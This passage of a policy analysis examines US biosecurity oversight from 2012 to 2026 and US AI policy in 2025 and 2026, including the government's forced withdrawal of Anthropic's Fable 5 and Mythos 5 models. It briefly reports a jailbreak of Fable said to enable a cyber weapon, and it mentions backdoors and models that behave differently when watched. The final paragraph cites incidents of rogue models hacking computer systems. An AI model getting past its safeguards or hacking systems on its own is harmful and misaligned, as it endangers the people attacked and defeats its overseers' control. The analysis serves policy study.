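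On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, regardless of who funded it. The pause initially affected about twenty NIH projects, and the agency later exempted several of them. The advisory board met again to help develop a replacement policy, and in 2016 it recommended extra review before funding for a small subset of gain-of-function research.

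HHS adopted a review framework in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause. The framework covered proposals to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a pathogen that scientists have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that is likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. The framework exempted work to develop vaccines and to monitor natural strains. The agency considering a grant, usually the NIH, sent proposals that seemed to qualify to a panel of officials from across HHS. The agency made the funding decision after the panel gave its advice.

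By early 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects. The first two came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of their approval from press reports in 2019. The low number could mean that almost nobody was proposing such experiments, or that the NIH was referring too few of them to the panel. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because the NIH made the first selection and HHS did not publish the panel's deliberations.

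### Division of labor or gap

The five questions from the first section give very different answers for the growth plan and the oversight policies.

| Question | Blueprint, 2012 | DURC policy, 2012 | Review framework, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name catastrophic harm? | Misuse, of unstated severity | Yes, including mass casualties | Yes, pandemics |
| Does it attach a duty? | None on misuse | Agencies review projects and report | Funding agency refers proposals |
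| Is the reviewer separate from the promoter? | No reviewer | No | Partly; a department panel advises |
| Is there money and a deadline? | Neither for preventing misuse | Deadlines, but no budget | Review before funding, but no budget |
| Does it reach private actors? | No | Only through federal funding | Only through HHS funding |

The administration arguably divided the work between two documents. OSTP released both the Blueprint and the DURC policy, so the office promoting biotechnology knew about the risk and was acting on it. Keeping the DURC policy separate let specialists define the dangerous experiments precisely and report to the president's homeland security adviser. A paragraph on security in the Blueprint would not have changed the bird flu studies, because the NIH had funded them before the plan existed.

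The Blueprint recommended moving discoveries from university laboratories into companies, but the new oversight depended on federal research funding. An invention that followed the recommended path could therefore leave the review system. Companies were still subject to the Select Agent Regulations, which controlled possession of listed pathogens, and to a criminal statute that banned biological weapons. Neither required a company to consider how someone else might misuse the results of a legitimate experiment.

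Most of the businesses in the plan made fuels, plastics, crops or medicines, and reviewing all of their research for weapons potential would have been expensive and found very little. The Blueprint could have proposed a narrower measure. In 2010 HHS had asked companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders voluntarily, and the Blueprint could have proposed requiring recipients of federal biotechnology grants to buy only from companies that did so, a condition the White House adopted in 2024. This would have influenced private suppliers through their customers, without a new statute and without slowing down biofuel plants. The Blueprint already proposed using federal purchasing to create markets for plant-based products, but it did not propose using the government's spending power to improve security.

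## United States biosecurity rules from 2022 to 2026

On September 12, 2022, President Biden signed an order to expand American biotechnology. The 2012 Blueprint had left misuse to other parts of government, but Biden's order made safety and security part of the growth plan. President Trump cancelled the order in March 2025. Within eight weeks he signed another, which suspended some of the riskiest research that the government was funding. Safety rules for scientists on federal grants therefore became stricter in 2025, although the cancellation of the growth plan alone would suggest that they had weakened.

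### Safety inside the growth plan

In the order, Biden made it federal policy to "elevate biological risk management as a cornerstone" of biotechnology research and manufacturing. He asked five agencies to report on what biotechnology could do for health, energy, farming, supply chains and basic research, and each report had to include recommendations on biosafety and biosecurity. In a section that dealt only with risk, he directed HHS to set up a Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative, through which agencies that fund the life sciences would pay for research on safer methods and use their grants to encourage good practice. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to write a plan.

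Judged by the five questions in the first section, this improved on the Blueprint. Biden named both accidental and deliberate harm, though not its possible scale, and set deadlines for specific departments. But the duties were mostly to plan, report and invest, and none would have stopped an experiment. HHS was also responsible for the initiative, even though its own NIH pays for much of the research in question, and all of it depended on money from Congress.

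The U.S. Government's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Innovation Initiative Plan for the Bioeconomy* (2024) was due in March 2023 and came out 21 months late. In it, HHS formally established the initiative, which had existed only as an instruction for more than two years. A working group of over 50 federal experts, led by the NIH, recommended more research on biosafety, better training and a stronger safety culture. Some of this was badly needed, such as studies of how often laboratory accidents happen and what causes them, which are basic facts for anyone writing safety rules. But the group only asked agencies to consider its recommendations. The initiative would not make policy, and the money would have to come from future budgets.

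It was up to Trump to propose those budgets. On March 14, 2025, he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), which rescinded 19 of Biden's executive actions. Bergeson and Hutton (2025) report in *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing* that the bioeconomy order was one of them. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Biden had steered money into "radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives under the guise of environmental policy". This complaint is about climate spending, and the fact sheet contains no criticism of the safety section, which was rescinded with the rest of the order.

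One disadvantage of putting safety measures into a promotion strategy is that a new president may drop the strategy for reasons unrelated to pathogens, and the safety measures end with it. The 2012 policy on dual-use research was a separate document, and it outlasted two changes of president.

### The commission and the race with China

Three weeks after the revocation, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, created by Congress, published its own growth plan. Four of its 12 members are sitting senators and representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) summarizes the commission's final report of April 8. The commissioners warn that China has treated biotechnology as a priority for 20 years and is close to dominating it. They say the United States must respond within three years or it may suffer a setback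 "from which we may never recover". They ask for at least $15 billion over five years. Their 49 recommendations to Congress, in six areas, include a coordination office under the president, simpler regulation and limits on Chinese access to American biological data.

The main recommendation on safety, numbered 4.4A, comes under the heading "Out-innovate our strategic competitors". A few others touch on the subject, such as one on ethical principles for military use. The count of one in 49 is a poor measure of how much the commissioners cared about safety, just as word counts are misleading in surveys of strategies. Recommendation 4.4A is more demanding than anything in Biden's order. It includes a licensing system for laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms, enforcement of gene synthesis screening, and a channel for whistleblowers. However, the chapter does not specify funding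 for any of these measures.

*Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, a chapter by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, gives an unusually blunt official explanation of why oversight lags. According to the chapter, many of the agencies responsible for biosafety and biosecurity regard the work as "peripheral to their core missions and mandates" and have no incentive to take it on. The commissioners do not name the agencies or explain how they established this, but the delays they cite are consistent with it. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening, first issued in 2010, and 10 years to modernize its oversight of dual-use research. Different offices also inspect the same laboratories on different timetables and ask the same questions.

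The commissioners are just as critical of the tools. They describe the moratorium as a stop-work order that makes innovators lose time, money and public trust. They say the list of dangerous organisms works for known hazards but poorly for new ones. They add that the government has never routinely evaluated either tool, so it does not know how much innovation it loses or how much safety it gains. This lack of evaluation weakens any confident claim about the later rules, whether from supporters or critics.

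The commissioners' remedy is a single body to fund safety research, write the rules and enforce them. They consider the Commerce Department "the logical place" for it, partly because the department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards, and partly because it has "a culture of promoting innovation". Erwin Chargaff objected in the 1970s to this kind of conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it, but the commissioners treat the promotional culture as an advantage.

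The commissioners' choice of the Commerce Department is defensible. The department is not a major funder of pathogen research, so unlike the NIH in the bird flu dispute, it would have no grants of its own to defend. Rules written by people who understand production might also be easier to follow. But an agency that measures its success by an industry's growth will find it hard to shut down a profitable part of that industry. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator, among the risks facing synthesis rules. The commissioners present their proposal as only one solution, and their notes cite proposals for a dedicated national agency and for an independent authority.

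### From oversight to prohibition

In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the research policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 into one, covering both dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Like its predecessors, the new policy set conditions on federal funding, and reviewers could approve risky work if the researchers managed the danger.

In his order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" and told officials to replace the 2024 policy. The NIH informed scientists in two notices, which it lists in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The second, on June 18, dealt with terminating or suspending projects. The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for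 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It is dated July 20 and was released on July 28.

The policy bans federal funding for research on a biological agent that meets two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or run a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful;
2. defeating immunity or a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
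4. making it more stable or transmissible;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or the loss of a major farm export. The ban does not cover design work done only on a computer unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

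The outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main differences are that drafters dropped the list of 15 agents and replaced case-by-case management with a prohibition. Without a list, the rule can cover coronaviruses and organisms that nobody has made yet. It might also have covered the Australian mousepox experiment if an American team had done it with federal money. The possible consequences include hazardous information, which was the concern about the mousepox paper. The team did not foresee its result, so a review beforehand might not have caught it. Under the new rule, however, the researchers would have had to stop at once and notify their funder within 24 hours.

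Work that might produce one of the outcomes, but is not certain to, can still be funded after a longer review. The lead scientist declares in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it may fall into one, the scientist and a committee at the institution first analyze its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the category that cannot be funded. A single federal review board then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the agency decides whether to fund the work.

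Under the 2017 framework, the NIH chose which proposals to refer to the HHS panel, and outsiders could not tell whether the panel saw so few because few qualified or because the NIH held them back. The new rules fix this weakness by requiring agencies to pass scientists' declarations to the new board. The board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report nothing dangerous, and it must publish its recommendations every year. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set up the board and do not have to follow its advice.

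The penalties are also new. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so a false declaration can lead to prosecution for fraud.

### The price of a broad ban

Scientists objected first to the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to a digest of press coverage, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). His concern is reasonable, because the drafters define a "potential" outcome as one to which experts would give a "non-trivial likelihood", but they do not define the "substantial risk" that makes research forbidden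 rather than reviewable. Scientists have to decide which category an experiment falls into before doing it, and a wrong answer could cost their whole university its grants. Cautious institutions will probably avoid any research that might be judged forbidden.

The vagueness comes partly from replacing lists with rules about outcomes. Laboratories can quickly check whether a list covers their work, but people can disagree about how to interpret such rules. The commissioners and many biosecurity specialists favored moving away from lists, and any version of that change would have created some uncertainty. Detailed guidance with worked examples could reduce it. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue their guidance, subject to final approval by the president's office.

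The second objection is that the ban will stop useful work. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said the categories are broad enough to impede the country's response to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to spend on safer facilities and training instead. Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also feared for outbreak preparedness. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told reporters she thought officials meant to discourage infectious disease research in general.

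Tuberculosis projects illustrate the critics' concern. The suspension that began in 2025 halted some of them, although tuberculosis is a common disease and not an engineered threat. Researchers may breed resistant strains in the laboratory to learn how the bacterium survives antibiotics, and resistance to treatment is on the list of outcomes. Whether a resistant strain could have "significant negative societal consequences" is a matter of judgment, particularly if patients already carry similar strains. Galen Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, a policy update for a federation of biology societies, notes that work flagged in the NIH's June 2025 pause stays suspended until the new guidance is final. A project flagged on the basis of that judgment could therefore be suspended for well over a year.

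The government replies that the ban covers only the worst cases. The NIH's director called it the first explicit prohibition on research that could seriously endanger American lives, and said it fulfilled a promise to the public, in the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The health department (HHS) also praised it in *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026). The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or defenses against bioterrorism. The policy also provides for a review within 30 days when an emergency or national security requires it.

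That answers the worry about vaccines better than the worry about tuberculosis. Most treatments begin with basic studies of how a microbe works, which are not yet medical products. The 2017 framework had outright exemptions, whereas the 2026 policy has only a footnote saying that reviewers should weigh medical benefits against the possible harm. Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the ban will prevent or how much danger it will remove, so the size of any overcorrection is unknown. The case for a narrow ban is strong, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions and very few projects carry that risk. However, the suspension of tuberculosis work suggests that officials have not yet made the ban that narrow.

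### Screening orders for DNA

Rules on gene synthesis developed separately and more slowly. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, and in the following years companies, not the government, took the first precautions. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes everything since as a series of reactive steps. On April 29, 2024, the White House science office made screening a condition of federal research money. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, grant holders had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the rules, though suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

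Trump's May 2025 order also told the science office to update this framework, as EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) explains. The office issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life-science money will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. They will also have to check who the customer is and keep records for at least eight years. If the software flags an order, the software's operator will report it to federal authorities such as the FBI.

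Several of these steps are stricter than before. The 2024 framework called for checking each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, although it had already scheduled a change for October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NIST will now test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The penalties match those for dangerous research, including loss of federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the institution.

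Grant holders have until July 13, 2027, to switch to certified suppliers of DNA and RNA, and until October 11, 2027, to do the same for the machines, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a bulletin on regulatory changes. The older requirements stay in force until then.

Specialists mostly welcomed the policy but identified gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives their views. Drew Endy of Stanford regarded the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but pointed out that someone could order pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from several companies and join them. Any threshold has this problem, and a lower one would raise more false alarms because very short sequences occur in many harmless organisms. Gronvall noted that the rules for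 machines cover only new ones. The policy suggests that manufacturers buy back or exchange the many already in use, but does not require it. She also noted that pathogens can be altered without synthesizing DNA from scratch.

Funding is a more immediate problem. The whole system depends on NIST to write the standards, verify the software and maintain the catalogue of dangerous sequences. These duties are subject to available funding, and Endy doubted that enough would arrive in time. If NIST falls behind, laboratories could be legally required to buy from certified suppliers before there are enough of them.

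### Why the rules stop at federal money

All these policies came from the executive branch, which limits their reach. A president can attach conditions to federal money, but binding a company that takes none generally requires a statute. The July 2026 policy acknowledges in its first footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require "additional statutory action". For privately funded work, it provides for an interagency group to explore the options.

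Officials have used conditions on federal funding to reach research that others pay for. Under the July policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must also identify risky research funded by others and report it every year, but is only encouraged to stop it. The NIH's draft biosafety rules would go further. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency proposes that an institution with any NIH funding follow the rules in all its biohazard research, whoever pays for it. The agency also asks the public how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions without NIH funding.

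| Measure | Who must comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 bioeconomy order | Federal agencies | Revoked in March 2025 |
| July 2026 research policy | Recipients of federal life-science money | Institutions must have review committees by January 2027 |
| November 2026 synthesis policy | Recipients of federal life-science money | In full force from October 2027 |
| Draft NIH biosafety policy | Institutions with NIH money | Comments closed in October 2026 |
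| S. 3741 | Gene synthesis providers | In a Senate committee |

A start-up with private investors and no federal grants must still follow the Select Agent Regulations and the criminal law on biological weapons. But it is allowed to try to make an unlisted virus more transmissible without asking the new review board, and to buy DNA from a company that does no screening. The July policy puts pressure on it only by warning that lax oversight could count against a future application for federal money.

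Market pressure may close some of the gap in DNA screening. A supplier with both university and private customers may find it simpler to screen every order, and Hopkins argues that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to do the same. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has an incentive not to screen, because screening costs money and its competitors may skip it. Someone planning an attack would look for such a supplier. This is why large American synthesis companies have asked to be regulated. In June 2026, several of their leaders signed the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to Congress, together with Nobel laureates and the heads of four major AI companies.

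Congress has two bills on gene synthesis before it. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on January 29. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace the bill in part to the biotechnology commission's proposals, so the commission's preference for the Commerce Department may become law, at least for gene synthesis. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and also has support from both parties. Its official purpose is to secure DNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", and Congress's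 power over that commerce would allow the bill to bind private sellers.

Neither bill had passed by mid-November. S. 3741 went to the Senate's commerce committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows the House bill still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bills have support from both parties and from the industry, but Hopkins counts congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the bills and enact the combined version early in the next Congress, giving the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

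## United States AI plans and controls, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, about two months after President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, the White House published a strategy for winning a global race in AI. The strategy recommends several measures against misuse but does not mention alignment risk by name. In June 2026, the administration used export rules to make Anthropic, an American AI company, withdraw two of its models worldwide, a step the strategy had not proposed.

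### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers deregulation, research, and the use of AI by companies and government. The infrastructure pillar is mostly about data centers, electricity, and chip factories. The pillar on international diplomacy and security covers exports of American AI, controls on chip sales to rivals, and the dangers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems). The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends limiting federal AI funding for states whose AI rules would undermine that funding. It also recommends reviewing the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations in case they hold back innovation.

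Every measure in the plan is a recommendation, even where the text uses verbs like "require" or "mandate". The plan has no budget, and its safety passages set no deadlines.

The most demanding safety measure is in the last passage, on biosecurity. The advisers warn that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful pathogens. They recommend requiring every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing this requirement rather than relying on voluntary promises. They also want government and industry to work out how suppliers can share data about suspicious customers. The government largely carried out the screening recommendation in its November 2026 gene synthesis policy, but the requirement did not come from the plan, because Trump had already ordered new screening rules in May 2025.

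The plan covers model evaluation in its sections on innovation and security. In the innovation section, the advisers treat evaluations mainly as a way to measure whether AI is reliable enough to use. They recommend guidelines for federal agencies, investment in places to try out new systems, and meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers. They also recommend that regulators "explore" using evaluations when applying existing law. In the security section, the advisers warn that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office within NIST, test frontier models for these dangers with their developers. CAISI would also examine foreign systems for backdoors, which are hidden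 features that an outsider can exploit.

This testing expanded in May 2026, when CAISI reached agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to an unsigned Helpers Blog post, *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those earlier agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing. They also depended on the companies' consent.

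The advisers concede that developers often cannot explain why an AI system produces a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. They recommend a research program on control, robustness and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, would lead it. The advisers also want the next national research plan to prioritize these subjects and academics to test AI systems for weaknesses in a "hackathon". Trump's main AI order of June 2026 does not address any of this. But in a memorandum he signed three days later, the Congressional Research Service reports, he told national security agencies to ensure that any AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". That standard does not cover the models that companies sell to everyone else.

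### Misuse and alignment in the plan

America's AI Action Plan is much more specific about misuse than about alignment. It names the weapons of concern, assigns an office to test for them, and proposes a purchasing rule with enforcement. It does not discuss loss of control, and it uses the word "alignment" only in other senses, as in a proposal to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". The introduction includes a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which could include a system that pursues aims of its own, but none of the recommendations addresses that danger.

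The interpretability program could still reduce alignment risk, because a researcher who can read a model's internal workings is more likely to notice an unintended aim. But the advisers support it because they want AI that the armed forces can rely on when lives are at stake. That reason matters when officials choose projects, since a program designed around military reliability might fund research into why a system misidentified a vehicle before research into whether a system behaves differently when watched. Even so, Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, found that some AI safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support.

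The plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, complicates its measures against misuse. The advisers see these models as valuable to start-ups, researchers and American influence, and they let the developer decide whether to release one. They do not say what the government should do if an open model turns out to help people build weapons. Nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded, so tests would have to find the danger before release, but the plan does not require developers to wait for the results.

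### The March recommendations and the June order

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. A December 2025 order had directed two of Trump's advisers to prepare the proposals, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers seven areas, including child safety, copyright, free speech and jobs. One item, on the dangers of frontier models, appears in a chapter on communities and small businesses, between a proposal on scams targeting the elderly and one on grants for small firms. Under it, Congress would ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models and draw up plans to "mitigate potential concerns", partly by consulting developers.

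Other proposals would have limited who could regulate AI. The White House asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body and to stop states from regulating AI development, partly because development has implications for national security. States would also lose the power to penalize a developer when someone else breaks the law with its model, such as a criminal group that uses it in an attack. There is a reasonable case for leaving national security to the federal government, since fifty states cannot each run classified tests. But the White House wanted to remove state rules without putting any federal safety duty on frontier developers in their place.

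In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the June order to that announcement. A May draft would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before other organizations received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

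Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It sets deadlines for agencies but makes participation voluntary for companies. Within 60 days, officials had to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which specializes in electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had to lead the design of a framework through which developers could volunteer these models for government review. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer shared a model with other trusted partners, and would help to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes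 a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

The test covers only hacking. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not qualify for review. This gap may matter little for general-purpose models, which tend to improve at many things together, but a specialized biology model could easily fall into it. The test also measures what a model can do when asked, so it doesn't show whether the model would do it unasked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a broader scheme eight days after the order. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers.

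The Congressional Research Service places the order in a broader shift from AI safety, which includes making systems follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack. Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, belonged to the earlier approach. The service also sees practical weaknesses in the new framework, because developers can refuse to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the dangers, and the order provides no new money. The order told the Treasury to set up a new clearinghouse on software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

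### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version open to the public, without a license. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would switch off both models for every customer. The company later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

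The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can notify a single company by letter that it needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this case the first in which the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

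The legal basis was weak in places. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the *Harvard Law Review*, the department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Even if the models fall under these laws, the government has to show that using one counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count, but Fable's users receive answers, not the model's code or weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein thought some answers might themselves be controlled information, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberattack tool, but according to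 the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the letter was about the models and did not mention particular answers. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a signatory of the Action Plan, publicly gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that it could jailbreak Fable, or get around the model's safeguards. He said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few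 minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts. Somewhat more is known about the terms of the settlement. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Anthropic trained new filters that it said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time, and CAISI stress-tested them. The company expected the filters to block harmless coding requests more often too. The trade publication GovConWire reported that Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, including access to models before release. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that both models returned on July 1.

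### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were still under controls, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 and released it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the request followed concerns from the White House's cyber policy office and its science and technology office. Officials would approve customers one by one, giving intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

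The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, went to court to obtain information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could harm safety considerably, because the British government's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. In November 2026, The Information reported that officials were still withholding details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

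Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, describes the result as a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". He argues that no developer could safely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. His organization is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the program would work as an involuntary licensing system. However, "licensing" may suggest more order than there was. Applicants for an ordinary license can read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal, but no developer can be sure of doing either here.

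### The case for neglect

The plan is evidence for the claim that a growth-first government neglected catastrophic risk, because it funds nothing and obliges no company to do anything. The March recommendations strengthen that claim. But the five questions have different answers when applied to what the government did in June.

| Question | Action Plan, July 2025 | Order of June 2, 2026 | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
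|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name catastrophic harm? | Yes, several kinds of weapon | Cyber threats only | No specific danger |
| Does it attach a duty? | No, only recommendations | Yes, on agencies | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Is the body in charge separate from the promoter? | No; Commerce tests models and promotes exports | Largely; the NSA decides which models qualify | No; Commerce |
| Is there money and a deadline? | Neither | Deadlines, but no new money | Immediate effect |
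| Does it reach private actors? | Mostly through cooperation and grants | Only volunteers | Yes, one company |

The claim fails for cyber misuse. The government set up a test for it, put a security agency in charge, and removed a commercial product from hundreds of millions of users. No American biosecurity policy has done anything comparable to a private company. The third row of the table shows that the Commerce Department, which is supposed to help American companies sell AI abroad under the Action Plan, stopped Anthropic from doing so. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry is therefore not always lenient, at least when the president's staff want strictness.

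The government has done less about biological misuse, which the plan rated as a near-future risk alongside cyberattacks. By November 2026, binding rules limited where federal grant holders could buy DNA, and CAISI could test models for biological dangers if their developers agreed. But the June order set no test or threshold specific to biology. This is some evidence that the government underweighted biological risk by its own standard, but the evidence is limited because agencies may also run classified biological tests.

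The charge of neglect fits alignment risk best but is also hardest to prove there. Neither the plan nor the order assesses the risk of loss of control, so neither provides a basis for judging the government's response. Officials had reason to make such an assessment, since the plan acknowledges that frontier systems are poorly understood and hard to predict. Conner mentions numerous recently disclosed incidents in which rogue models had hacked computer systems, so the danger was not purely theoretical by the second half of 2026.

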